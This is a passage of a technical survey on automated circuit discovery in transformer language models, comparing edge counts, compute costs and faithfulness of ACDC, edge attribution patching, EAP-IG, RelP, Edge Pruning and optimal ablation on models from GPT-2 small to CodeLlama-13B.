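- edges into MLP blocks: $\sum_{l=0}^{11} (13+13l) = 1{,}014$;
- edges into the logits: $1 + 13 \times 12 = 157$.

These add up to 32,491. Conmy and colleagues report 32,923 for the same model. Miller and colleagues explain that the ACDC software also counts "direct computation" and "placeholder" edges, although the underlying graph is equivalent. The difference is 432 edges, or three for each of the 144 heads. The same correction works for a four-layer model with eight heads per layer and no MLP blocks. The derivation gives 1,281 edges, and adding three for each of the 32 heads gives the 1,377 that Conmy and colleagues report.

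Newer models have larger graphs. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studies models ranging from Gemma 2 2B, with 234 heads and MLP blocks, to Qwen3 4B, with 1,188. The table applies the same counting rules to these models.

| Model | Head inputs | Heads and MLP blocks | Edges | Edges per node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | Undivided | 156 | 11,467 | 74 |
| GPT-2 small | Undivided | 156 | 11,611 | 74 |
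| GPT-2 small | Query, key, value | 156 | 32,491 | 208 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Undivided | 234 | 27,002 | 115 |
| Pythia-1.4b | Undivided | 408 | 80,581 | 198 |
| Qwen3 4B | Undivided | 1,188 | 689,599 | 580 |

The quadratic growth comes from the fact that nearly every pair of components in different layers shares an edge. Writing $n = (H+1)L$ for the number of nodes, the formula for Pythia becomes

$$E = 1 + 2n + \frac{L-1}{2L}\,n^2$$

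so in a deep model $E$ is close to $n^2/2$. From Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b, the number of nodes grows by a factor of 2.6 and the number of edges by a factor of 7.

### Quadratic edges, exponential paths

The cost of ACDC grows quadratically with the number of components, though some papers call the growth exponential. *PAHQ* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for speeding up edge search, describes the cost as quadratic in one place but refers elsewhere to "exponential growth in computational cost" as models get larger.

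Paths do grow exponentially. In GPT-2 small with undivided heads, a path can pass through one of the 12 heads in a layer or skip them all, which makes 13 options. It can then pass through the MLP block or skip it, which makes two. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of paths by 26, and 12 layers give

$$26^{12} \approx 9.5 \times 10^{16}$$

even before we distinguish token positions. A thirteenth layer would multiply the number of paths by 26 again, but would add only about 2,000 edges to the existing 11,611. Testing every edge is thus expensive but possible in a model of this size, while testing every path is not.

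### How ACDC works

ACDC automates the backward tracing that researchers had done by hand. It begins with the full graph $G$ and removes edges until only the circuit $H$ is left:

1. Run the model on the clean prompts and keep its output probabilities. Run it on the corrupted prompts and store every component's output.
2. Set $H = G$ and sort the nodes from output to input, so that the logits come first.
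3. At each node, take the incoming edges one at a time. Run the clean prompts with that edge ablated, along with all the edges already removed, and measure the KL divergence from the full model.
4. Remove the edge for good if

$$D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H \setminus \{e\}) - D_{KL}(G \,\|\, H) < \tau$$

and otherwise put it back. Then go on to the next edge.

Working backwards from the output saves some tests. By the time the search reaches a component, it has already tested that component's outgoing edges. If it has removed them all, nothing that enters the component can affect the output, so the search can remove the incoming edges without testing them.

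The threshold $\tau$ controls the size of the circuit. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the four-layer model for a task in which it completes the documentation of a Python function. Raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.095 shrank the circuit from 258 of the 1,377 edges to 34 and increased the KL divergence from 0.33 to 1.2. The threshold limits the loss from each removal but not the total. Twenty removals that each raise the divergence by 0.05 would all pass a threshold of 0.0575, yet together they would raise it by 1.

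The result can also depend on the order of the tests. At an OR gate with two inputs, ACDC removes whichever edge it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues test senders in later layers first and, within a layer, heads with higher numbers first. They found that the order changed the results in one case, a study of induction heads.

ACDC can also miss heads that lower the right answer's logit, such as the two negative heads in the IOI circuit. If the search uses the logit difference as its score, ablating an edge from such a head can improve the score, and ACDC removes any edge whose ablation does so. Conmy and colleagues didn't recover the negative heads at any threshold with this score. With KL divergence, they recovered them only at very low thresholds. One circuit found at such a threshold had 443 edges and also included heads that the manual analysis had not found.

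They also tried making the search match the model's logit difference instead of maximising it, but this was unstable. During one run of an early version, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the full model's was about 3.55. An edge that ACDC would keep when the circuit's logit difference is below the model's may look harmful when it is above.

### How many runs does it take?

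For each batch of prompts, ACDC needs one clean run, one corrupted run and at most one more run per edge. One run per edge is enough because the receiving component's new input can be calculated by adding and subtracting stored values. Path patching as the IOI researchers practised it needs an extra run, as the LessWrong post *How to Do Patching Fast* explains, because the receiver's altered input depends on MLP blocks that the model must first recompute.

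The number of runs therefore grows linearly with the number of edges and quadratically with the number of nodes. ACDC visits each edge only once. An algorithm that tested all the remaining edges after each removal, in order to remove the weakest, would need a number of tests quadratic in the number of edges, which could reach 528 million on the 32,491-edge graph.

Each run also takes more compute in a larger model. If compute per run is proportional to the number of parameters, it grows by a factor of about 9 from Pythia-160m to Pythia-1.4b. Since the number of edges also grows by a factor of 7, a full search would take about 60 times as much compute.

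Measured times vary widely with the graph and the threshold. Conmy and colleagues found a circuit for IOI in 8 minutes on one NVIDIA A100 data-centre GPU, using 50 prompts and undivided heads. Larger experiments that kept more than 10% of the edges sometimes took several hours. Wang, Yang and colleagues measured 99 minutes for GPT-2 on IOI with a threshold of 0.001, compared with 4 minutes for a four-layer attention-only model and 28 seconds for a two-layer one.

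Studies rarely run just one search. Wang, Yang and colleagues compared methods across 21 thresholds. At 99 minutes per search, that would take about 35 hours for one model and task, although higher thresholds probably run faster. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models, 15 of them from Pythia-1.4b. On the graph of 80,581 edges, 15 searches could require about 1.2 million tests. So ACDC can run on a model with more than a billion parameters, but repeating it to check whether a circuit is stable multiplies an already large amount of computation.

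### Making each test cheaper

Software can reduce the time per test without changing what the test measures. The official ACDC code intervenes on edges individually, through small functions attached to the model, and slows down as the circuit keeps more edges. AutoCircuit, a library that Miller and colleagues released, handles all the edges into a component in a single operation. It keeps two arrays, one with every sender's output from the corrupted run and one with the outputs from the current run, and computes each component's input as

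$$x_v' = x_v + \sum_{u \text{ before } v} m_{uv}\,(\tilde z_u - z_u)$$

where $m_{uv}$ is 1 for an ablated edge and 0 for the rest. Ablating ten thousand edges then takes the same time as ablating one. The method needs more memory, since it holds a separate vector for every sender at every token. For GPT-2 small with 50 prompts of 13 tokens, each array takes about 300 megabytes at standard precision.

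AutoCircuit also saves work by storing the results of earlier layers. When ACDC tests an edge into a component, it has not yet removed anything before that component, so the earlier activations are still clean and the run can start from that component's layer. Most edges enter the later layers, so the average test in GPT-2 small recomputes only a little over a third of the layers.

Miller and colleagues compared the two implementations on a two-layer model with 0.5 million parameters. AutoCircuit was significantly faster, and its running time didn't depend on how many edges the circuit kept. According to *How to Do Patching Fast*, this comparison combines the array method with the stored layers, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of either. The ratio should be similar in larger models, according to the post, but it doesn't show this because the official code was too slow to test conveniently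 on GPT-2 when the circuit kept more than half of the edges.

PAHQ instead does most of the arithmetic at lower precision. Reducing everything from 32 bits to 8 breaks the search. Wang, Yang and colleagues put the smallest step in the 8-bit format they discuss at $2^{-6}$, or about 0.016, so smaller changes round to zero and the search can't detect them. A small change can also be lost when it is added to a much larger number in the residual stream. PAHQ therefore keeps 32 bits for the head where the tested edge starts, 8 bits for the other heads and 16 bits for everything else.

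The table compares the methods on GPT-2 and IOI. The last column gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which measures how well a search separates the edges of the manually found circuit from the rest. Perfect separation scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Time (min:s) | Memory (GB) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 99:18 | 6.23 | 0.98 |
| ACDC, 8 bits throughout | 27:47 | 4.15 | 0.53 |
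| ACDC with PAHQ | 20:36 | 4.24 | 0.96 |

Most of PAHQ's speedup depends on scheduling. PAHQ has to copy each head's high-precision weights from main memory to the graphics processor, and it does this while other calculations are running. Without this overlap, the search took 94 minutes, barely less than with ordinary ACDC.

Both approaches reduce the time per test by some factor, but the number of edges to test still grows quadratically with the number of nodes. PAHQ's speed-up of 4.8 allows testing a graph with about 2.2 times as many nodes in the same time, or fewer because a larger model also takes longer to run. Wang, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the scaling problem for today's largest models. A larger reduction requires estimating the effects of many edges at once, with gradient scores or learned masks.

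### Token positions and neurons

An edge in an ordinary graph covers all token positions together. A finer graph that gives each position its own edges multiplies the number of tests again, this time by the length of the prompt. The IOI prompt about John and Mary has 13 tokens, which turns 32,491 edges into about 420,000. The growth is only linear in prompt length because each edge stays within one position, while the heads move information between positions.

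Conmy and colleagues left positions out of their search on the Python task because including them would have made it much slower on such long prompts. But the researchers who first studied the task had found that head 1.4 does two different jobs at two positions, and ACDC's output can't show this if the graph treats the head as the same node at every position.

Neurons are a much bigger step. The models that Li and Subramani study have between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. The smallest of these sets belongs to a model with 28 layers of 8,192 neurons, so the edges between neurons in different layers alone number

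$$8{,}192^2 \times \frac{28 \times 27}{2} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{10}$$

At 100 tests per second, testing the neurons one by one would take about 40 minutes, while testing the edges between them would take eight years. Li and Subramani need a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, so even for nodes they use gradient-based scores instead of individual tests.

### Finding the smallest circuit

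ACDC returns a small circuit, but not necessarily the smallest one that works. Trying every possible circuit is infeasible whether the circuits are made of nodes or edges. The 156 nodes of GPT-2 small have about $10^{47}$ subsets, and its 32,491 edges have about $10^{9781}$. A better search method might avoid most of these, but a short argument shows that it probably can't be fast on every network.

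Consider a map of towns joined by roads, and the problem of choosing as few towns as possible so that every road has a chosen town on at least one end. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Nobody knows an algorithm that solves every case in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the map, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Any such map can be turned into a network:

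- the input is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one;
- each town is a component that copies the input;
- each road is a component that outputs 1 if either of its two towns does;
- the final output is 1 only if every road outputs 1.

A circuit that keeps the output at 1 needs one edge from each road to the output, one edge into each road from one of its towns, and one edge from the input to each town it uses. With $R$ roads and $T$ towns in use, it needs at least $2R + T$ edges. The smallest circuit therefore uses the fewest towns, and a fast method for finding it would also solve the vertex cover problem.

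The same construction shows how ACDC can miss the smallest circuit. Suppose the only roads connect town A to B, C, D and E. Keeping only A gives a circuit of 9 edges. But if ACDC tests A's edge first at each road, it removes that edge every time, because the other town still supplies a 1. It ends up keeping B, C, D and E, which gives a circuit of 12 edges. Removing any one of those 12 would bring the output to 0, so the circuit looks minimal when its edges are tested one by one.

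Stronger demands on a circuit make the problem harder still. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) studies the related problem of finding input features that fix a network's output whatever values the other features take. For MLPs, even checking a proposed set of features is co-NP-complete, and deciding whether a set of a given size exists is complete for $\Sigma_2^p$, a class that theorists believe is harder than NP. Ordinary circuit discovery avoids this extra difficulty by checking a circuit against one fixed replacement, which takes one run per prompt, but its results cover only the prompts and replacement values that the researcher tried. Formal work on circuits themselves includes *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, by Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026),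 on automated discovery with provable guarantees.

Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can find the smallest circuit in every network, but trained transformers may have structure that makes the search easier, and a researcher may accept a circuit somewhat larger than necessary. Still, GPT-2 small does seem to contain components that need only one of several inputs, so the ambiguity in the road example isn't purely artificial. The worst-case argument also applies to finding the smallest set of nodes, so it doesn't explain why edge search takes more computation than node search. That difference comes from the number of edges to test.

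## How far do gradient scores and learned masks reduce the cost?

A researcher can use gradients to estimate the effect of ablating every edge in a transformer with two forward passes and one backward pass, no more than scoring every node takes. This removes most of the extra computation that edges require during scoring. The researcher still has to choose a circuit from the scores and test it, and some estimates are badly wrong. Learned masks need thousands of training steps instead of three passes, but they account for how edges act together and have worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

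### One gradient for all the edges

A gradient gives the slope of the metric with respect to every number inside the network. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed for language models, uses these slopes to predict what an ablation would do. Let $m$ be the metric, such as the logit difference, and suppose a researcher replaces a component's output $z_u$ with $\tilde z_u$. If the metric changed in proportion to the replacement, it would fall by

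$$s(u) = (z_u - \tilde z_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u}$$

The node's score is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, multiplied by the slope of the metric on the clean prompt. A positive score predicts that the ablation will lower the metric.

Ablating an edge changes the input of one component $v$ by the same difference. The edge's score therefore uses the slope at that input:

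$$s(u \to v) = (z_u - \tilde z_u)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, turned this into a search method called edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all the edges and keeps those with the largest absolute scores. They also show that one backward pass is enough, because the input $x_v$ is a sum and the metric's slope with respect to any one term equals its slope with respect to the total. All the edges into $v$ therefore share one gradient. The edges out of $u$ also share one difference.

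A forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives the values $\tilde z_u$, a forward pass on the clean prompt gives $z_u$, and a backward pass from the clean output gives the gradients. In GPT-2 small, these passes give 157 difference vectors (one for the embedding and one for each head and MLP block) and 445 gradients (one for each query, key and value input, each MLP block and the logits). Each of the 32,491 edge scores is the product of one difference vector and one gradient.

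For a prompt of 13 tokens, these products take about 0.3 billion multiplications, compared with about 1.1 billion for a single forward pass through the model's layers. Testing every edge individually takes up to 32,491 such passes.

### A node's score is the sum of its edges' scores

The output of $u$ enters the input sum of every later component, so the chain rule adds up the slopes at all those inputs:

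$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_u} = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

Multiplying both sides by the difference $z_u - \tilde z_u$ gives

$$s(u) = \sum_{v \text{ after } u} s(u \to v)$$

No route counts twice, because every route from $u$ to the output starts with exactly one of $u$'s outgoing edges. In code, each gradient has to come from the branch that leads into $v$, because the gradient on the shared residual stream at the same depth also includes effects through the components after $v$.

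Real ablation effects don't have to add up in this way. The table compares each real effect with its gradient estimate for the three small networks from earlier, in which component $a$ feeds both $b$ and the output $y$.

| Network | $a \to y$: real, estimated | $a \to b$: real, estimated | Node $a$: real, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed routes | 2, 2 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Compensation | 1, 1 | −1, 0 | 0, 1 |
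| Joint requirement | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 2 |

The network with opposed routes is linear, so all the estimates are exact. Its node score of 0.5 is the sum of two much larger edge scores with opposite signs. Ranking by node scores therefore has the same weakness here as ranking by real node effects.

In the compensation network, $b$ switches on only when $a$ falls below its clean value. The node score leaves out this compensation because it uses the slope on the clean prompt, and software treats the slope of $\max(0, \cdot)$ at 0 as 0. In the network with a joint requirement, both edge scores are correct, but their sum is twice the node's real effect.

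Node scores thus come free with edge scores, but not the other way round. The identity holds for signed scores on one prompt. After taking absolute values, one can say only that

$$|s(u)| \le \sum_{v \text{ after } u} |s(u \to v)|$$

and the gap between the two sides shows how much the node's connections cancel.

### What three passes leave to do

The number of products still grows with the number of edges, and so quadratically with the number of nodes. CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, has about 3.9 million edges and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers. Scoring all its edges takes about 20 billion multiplications per token, compared with about 13 billion for a forward pass. At this size, scoring every edge takes about as much computation as one or two extra passes, rather than millions.

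The calculation also has to store every sender's difference at every token. The gradients need less memory, because a program can use each one as the backward pass reaches it and then discard it.

Choosing the circuit is harder with edges than with nodes because the edges with the highest scores may not form connected routes. An edge into a head is useless if the circuit contains no edge out of that head, and a head with no incoming edges in the circuit receives only corrupted input. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) addresses part of this problem with a greedy search that starts from the logits. The search repeatedly adds the edge with the largest absolute score among those that lead into a component already in the circuit, so every chosen edge has a path to the output. The method then removes any components that still lack an input.

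Finally, the researcher has to run the circuit to check whether it works. For each task and method, Hanna and colleagues tested circuits of at least 17 sizes, from 30 to 1,000 edges. On the larger models GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and Pythia-2.8B, measuring faithfulness became the slowest step, and they limited it to 100 examples per task.

### How EAP compared with ACDC

Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP recovers circuits researchers had already found by hand. They used IOI, the Python documentation task and the greater-than task, in which a model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should choose two digits above 41. EAP distinguished the known circuit's edges from other edges better than ACDC did on IOI and greater-than, but ACDC with KL divergence did better on the documentation task.

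This was surprising, because EAP only approximates the ablations that ACDC carries out, and does so poorly. When Syed and colleagues compared estimated and real effects on the documentation task, a straight-line fit explained only about a quarter of the variation ($R^2 = 0.27$). The line had a slope of 0.53, so the estimates were on average about twice as large as the real effects.

A search can tolerate such errors if the important edges still rank highest. On IOI, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.14, compared with 0.008 for other edges, and only six edges outside the circuit had an absolute score above 0.25. Ranking by absolute score also keeps edges from heads that make the right answer less likely, which ACDC tends to remove when it uses the logit difference as its metric.

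However, a circuit can include nearly all the heads in a known circuit and still fail because it lacks a connection they depend on. Hanna and colleagues took the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the manual IOI circuit and ran it with everything else ablated. Its faithfulness was 0%, and the corresponding circuit for greater-than reached 51%.

Researchers can also run ACDC on only the edges that EAP keeps. This gave better results on the documentation task than EAP alone, and it needed far fewer tests than a full ACDC search.

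### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

A gradient gives the slope at the clean value, but an ablation may move the value far from there, which can make the linear estimate inaccurate. Attention is especially prone to this problem because its weights level off near 0 and 1. Suppose a head can attend to two positions, and its weight on the first is the sigmoid of the difference between their match scores. If the difference is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 after an ablation, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of 0.88. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. A query or key that determines where the head attends would then look irrelevant.

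Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found many such errors when they compared estimated and real effects of nodes in Pythia-12B. Their repair calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what happens afterwards. For a query node with clean attention weights $A$ and altered weights $A'$, the score becomes

$$(A - A')^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial A}$$

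Repairing all the query and key nodes takes less compute than two forward passes. The repair would take more compute on a graph of edges. Each sender changes a head's query or key differently, so every edge into a query or key would need its own attention weights.

Gradient scores can also be wrong when a node's effects partly cancel. Suppose that ablating a node lowers the metric by 2 through its direct route and raises it by 1.8 through later components, for a net drop of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the rise by 10%, the estimated drop is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, a tenth of the real effect. Edge scores avoid this error when the opposing routes leave the node by different edges, but routes that separate only after the receiving component can still cancel in an edge score.

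To find nodes hidden by cancellation, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This blocks some of the routes and disrupts the cancellation. They then average the absolute scores. A model with $L$ layers needs $L$ extra backward passes, far fewer than one run per node. The two repairs make up their method, AtP\*.

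They use the scores to decide which nodes to actually ablate, starting with the highest, and then ablate random groups of the remaining nodes to estimate how large an effect they may have missed. The scores make this feasible on models too large for ablating every node. Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron nodes on a 1,024-token prompt if each position counts separately.

### Averaging gradients between the two prompts

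EAP can't use KL divergence as its metric. The clean model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient at that point is also zero.

Hanna and colleagues solve this by taking gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the embeddings $e$ and $\tilde e$ of the two prompts in $K$ steps and averages the slopes:

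$$s_{IG}(u \to v) = (z_u - \tilde z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}\bigg|_{\tilde e + \frac{k}{K}(e - \tilde e)}$$

This helps in the attention example, where the average slope over five evenly spaced steps from −2 to 6 is 0.097, which gives an estimate of 0.78 for the real change of 0.88. The correction is less exact in a full model, because blending the embeddings in even steps doesn't move the values inside the network evenly. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that EAP-IG doesn't account for these uneven steps when it multiplies the average slope by the whole difference.

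EAP-IG with $K=5$ steps takes about five times as long as EAP. Hanna and colleagues got similar results with three steps on the tasks where they varied the number. Averaging the gradients from only the clean and corrupted prompts worked nearly as well, and EAP-IG clearly beat it on only one of six tasks.

The six tasks, all on GPT-2 small, included IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement, and naming the category a word belongs to. At a given number of edges, EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as EAP circuits. The difference was largest for subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges. EAP had scored the edge from the embedding to the first MLP block too low, and much of the computation depends on that edge. At 100 and 200 edges, pruning the components that had no input removed the whole circuit.

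But EAP-IG did not match real ablations in every case. On IOI with the logit difference, circuits chosen from individual edge ablations soon exceeded a faithfulness of 0.8, while those from both gradient methods levelled off at about 0.6. EAP-IG's estimates were also not consistently closer to the real effects than EAP's. Its advantage seems to be that it scores the few most important edges correctly. Its top edges overlapped more than EAP's with those from real ablations when 50 or fewer edges were compared, but not over the full ranking.

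### Changing the gradient rule

Another approach changes the backward pass so that only one pass is needed. *RelP* (2025) keeps the difference in activations from attribution patching but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. This older method for explaining a network's predictions sends a total amount of "relevance" backwards from the output and redistributes all of it at each layer.

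Ordinary gradient scores don't conserve their total in this way. Adding the scores of all the edges into a component gives

$$\sum_{u \text{ before } v} s(u \to v) = (x_v - \tilde x_v)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_v}$$

which equals the node score $s(v)$ if $v$ is linear, but may differ if it is not.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applies RelP to language models. It leaves the forward pass unchanged but treats three quantities as constants during the backward pass: the scale in each normalisation, the attention weights, and the factor by which the activation function multiplies its input. It also halves the gradient in MLP blocks that multiply two functions of their input, so that the input times the gradient equals the block's output. For example, if a block computes $2x \times 3x$ and $x = 1$, its output is 6, but the input times the gradient is 12 without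 the halving.

If attention weights are strictly treated as constants, no gradient reaches a head's queries or keys, so every edge into them scores zero. On IOI, these edges would include the connections from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, which are central to the known mechanism.

RelP has done well on graphs of individual MLP neurons. In tests of subject–verb agreement on Llama 3.1 8B, it found more faithful sets of neurons than integrated gradients in almost all settings, with one backward pass instead of ten. For edges, the researchers first selected 1,000 neurons, because scoring the connections between all of them would have taken too much compute. They got the best results when they also blocked gradients through the MLP blocks between the two neurons an edge connects, so that its score measured only the direct connection. About 100,000 edges then gave more than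 80% faithfulness. For edges between whole heads and MLP blocks, the best variant of RelP only tied with plain EAP on average across the five benchmark tasks that allow a comparison.

### Edge Pruning: training a mask for every edge

All these scores estimate an edge's importance with the rest of the model intact, or nearly so. When a circuit is run on its own, most of the other edges are corrupted, which can change that importance. At an OR gate, for example, both inputs may score close to zero although the circuit needs one of them.

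Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treat the choice of edges as a training problem. The model's weights stay fixed, and training adjusts only a mask on each edge:

1. **Separate the earlier outputs.** Edge Pruning replaces the running total in the residual stream with a list of all earlier outputs, from which each component can form its own sum.
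2. **Mask each read.** Each edge gets a mask $w_{uv}$ between 0 and 1, which blends the clean and corrupted values:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \big[\, w_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - w_{uv})\, \tilde z_u \,\big]$$

3. **Push the masks towards 0 or 1.** At each step, the program draws every mask at random from a distribution whose position is trainable. It stretches the draws to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 1, so many masks land exactly on an endpoint. With the position parameter at 0, about 3% of draws give a mask of exactly 0. At −3, about 71% do.
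4. **Train for faithfulness and sparsity.** The loss is the KL divergence between the model and the circuit, plus a penalty

$$\lambda_1 (t - s) + \lambda_2 (t - s)^2$$

where $s$ is the current sparsity (the share of edges removed) and $t$ is a target that rises from 0 during training. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are trainable too, but in the opposite direction, so the pressure increases while the sparsity lags behind the target.

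5. **Round the masks.** After training, the program takes the average mask value as the share of edges to keep. It then searches for the threshold that rounds exactly that share to 1, usually somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

It was difficult to remove enough edges by training edge masks alone. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore added a mask $w_u$ for each sending node and multiplied it by the mask of each edge leaving that node, so an edge is kept only if neither mask is 0. Setting one node mask to 0 removes all the edges that leave the node, so the method uses node ablation as a shortcut within an edge search.

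### Results on four GPT-2 tasks

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. The tasks were IOI with a single sentence template, IOI with 30 templates, greater-than, and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. Unlike earlier studies, they tested each circuit on examples they hadn't used to find it.

On single-template IOI and the pronoun task, Edge Pruning was about as faithful as the other methods when the circuits were large, and slightly more faithful when they were small. It was considerably more faithful on the other two tasks. For IOI with 30 templates, an Edge Pruning circuit with 1.2% of the edges matched an ACDC circuit with 3.2%.

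The next table gives KL divergence and running time for that task on one H100, a high-end data-centre GPU. All the circuits keep about 3.4% of the edges.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 in 5.2 hours | 0.88 in 11.3 hours | Not run |
| EAP | 3.47 in 21 seconds | 3.66 in 43 seconds | 3.78 in 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 in 46 minutes | 0.22 in 49 minutes | 0.20 in 51 minutes |

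Edge Pruning's running time hardly changes with the number of examples because it always trains for 3,000 steps of 32 examples each. EAP's running time is proportional to the number of examples, but using more than 200 didn't improve its circuits. So EAP is by far the fastest method at the dataset sizes where it makes sense to use it.

The KL divergence comparison somewhat favours Edge Pruning, which trains on that quantity, while EAP can't use it. The comparison also omits EAP-IG. Still, the gap is large. According to Bhaskar and colleagues, choosing randomly between the two names would give a divergence of 0.69, far lower than that of EAP's circuits.

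Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from programs, where the correct circuits are known. On GPT-2, Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the training from 12 random starting points and found different circuits of nearly the same size and faithfulness. For most pairs of circuits, the shared edges made up 50% to 70% of the distinct edges in the two, so circuits of equal size would share between two-thirds and four-fifths of their edges. This is what one would expect if some edges are interchangeable.

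To check whether the circuits reflected the model, the researchers also removed individual circuit edges from the full model and from the circuit. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit. Removing some edges made no difference to the model but a small difference to the circuit, perhaps because the circuit lacked a backup.

### Edge Pruning on CodeLlama-13B

Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to an instruction-tuned version of CodeLlama-13B, a model over 100 times the size of GPT-2 small. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that gave an instruction, and another using prompts that gave three solved examples.

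| Prompt | Edges in the circuit | Model accuracy | Circuit accuracy | Same answer as the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 82.00% | 79.25% | 90.00% |
| Solved examples | 1,464 | 89.25% | 87.25% | 91.25% |

Each circuit keeps less than 0.04% of the model's 3.9 million edges and loses less than 3 percentage points of accuracy. But accuracy overstates how closely the circuits match the model, because their answers differ from the model's on about one prompt in ten. The two circuits share 653 edges, and with these edges alone the model answers 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly.

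Each run used 32 H100 GPUs and 600 gigabytes of ordinary memory for about 35 hours, or 1,120 GPU-hours. The separate list of outputs is one reason for the high memory use. A full ACDC search would probably take far more GPU time. Scaling its 5.2 hours on GPT-2 by the number of edges and parameters gives a rough estimate of more than 60,000 GPU-hours for 200 examples. This suggests that masks made an edge search of this model practical for a well-equipped laboratory, but not for someone with a single GPU.

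The researchers found the circuit but interpreted only small parts of it, including a pair of heads that seem to combine an operator with the values on either side. They suggest that future work run a quick method such as EAP before Edge Pruning to leave fewer edges to train.

### Masks on weights, and learned replacement values

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks for edges and individual weights together. An edge mask controls whether one component receives another's output, and a weight mask can remove part of the calculation inside a component. The method also trains for completeness, meaning that the model should fail at the task when the circuit is removed. Yu and colleagues argue that circuits found by patching often perform near chance on their own, while the rest of the model can still do the task without them.

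Weight masks give training much more freedom than edge masks, because GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights in its layers and 32,491 edges. A search over so many masks may produce a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full model doesn't. Edge masks carry the same risk to a lesser degree. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent its computation. Training for completeness partly guards against this, because removing a subnetwork that the model doesn't use should leave its performance intact.

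Optimal ablation, from Li and Janson's *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (2024), makes the replacement value trainable. Instead of a corrupted value or an average, each ablated component sends the constant that does the least damage:

$$a_u^* = \arg\min_{a} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,\text{loss of the model when } z_u \text{ is replaced by } a\,\big]$$

Suppose a component outputs 0 on nine of ten prompts and 10 on the tenth, and a later component switches on whenever it receives more than 0.5. The average output is 1, so mean ablation turns the later component on for every prompt, which is wrong for nine of them. Replacing the output with 0 instead is wrong for only one. Since the average is a constant, the best constant can never do worse than mean ablation on the prompts used to fit it.

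In a circuit search, the constants that replace ablated edges can be trained alongside the edge masks. An edge then has to stay in the circuit only if it carries information that varies between prompts and that no constant can replace, so the circuit can be smaller for the same loss.

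## Which level finds better circuits?

Edge searches find better circuits when researchers use the same scoring method at both levels and judge a circuit by how closely it reproduces the model. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), attribution patching of edges beat attribution patching of nodes by this standard for all 11 pairs of model and task. Part of the gap probably comes from how the benchmark measures circuit size. An edge search that uses a poor scoring method can also do worse than a node search that uses a good one.

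### Programs compiled into transformers

The clearest test uses a model whose circuit researchers know in advance, such as a transformer that outputs the fraction of characters that are "x". Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, generates this transformer's weights from a short program.

Conmy and colleagues tried ACDC on that model, called X-Proportion, and on Reverse, which reverses a list. They count 10 edges in the X-Proportion circuit and 15 in the Reverse circuit.

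Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC with two methods that search over nodes. Subnetwork Probing (SP) trains a mask on each node. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) ranks nodes by a gradient score, which amounts to attribution patching without the signs. They scored each method separately on whether it picked the right nodes and whether it picked the right edges. The table gives the AUC for both when ablated activations are replaced with zeros.

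| Search | X-Proportion: nodes, edges | Reverse: nodes, edges |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC (searches edges) | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 |
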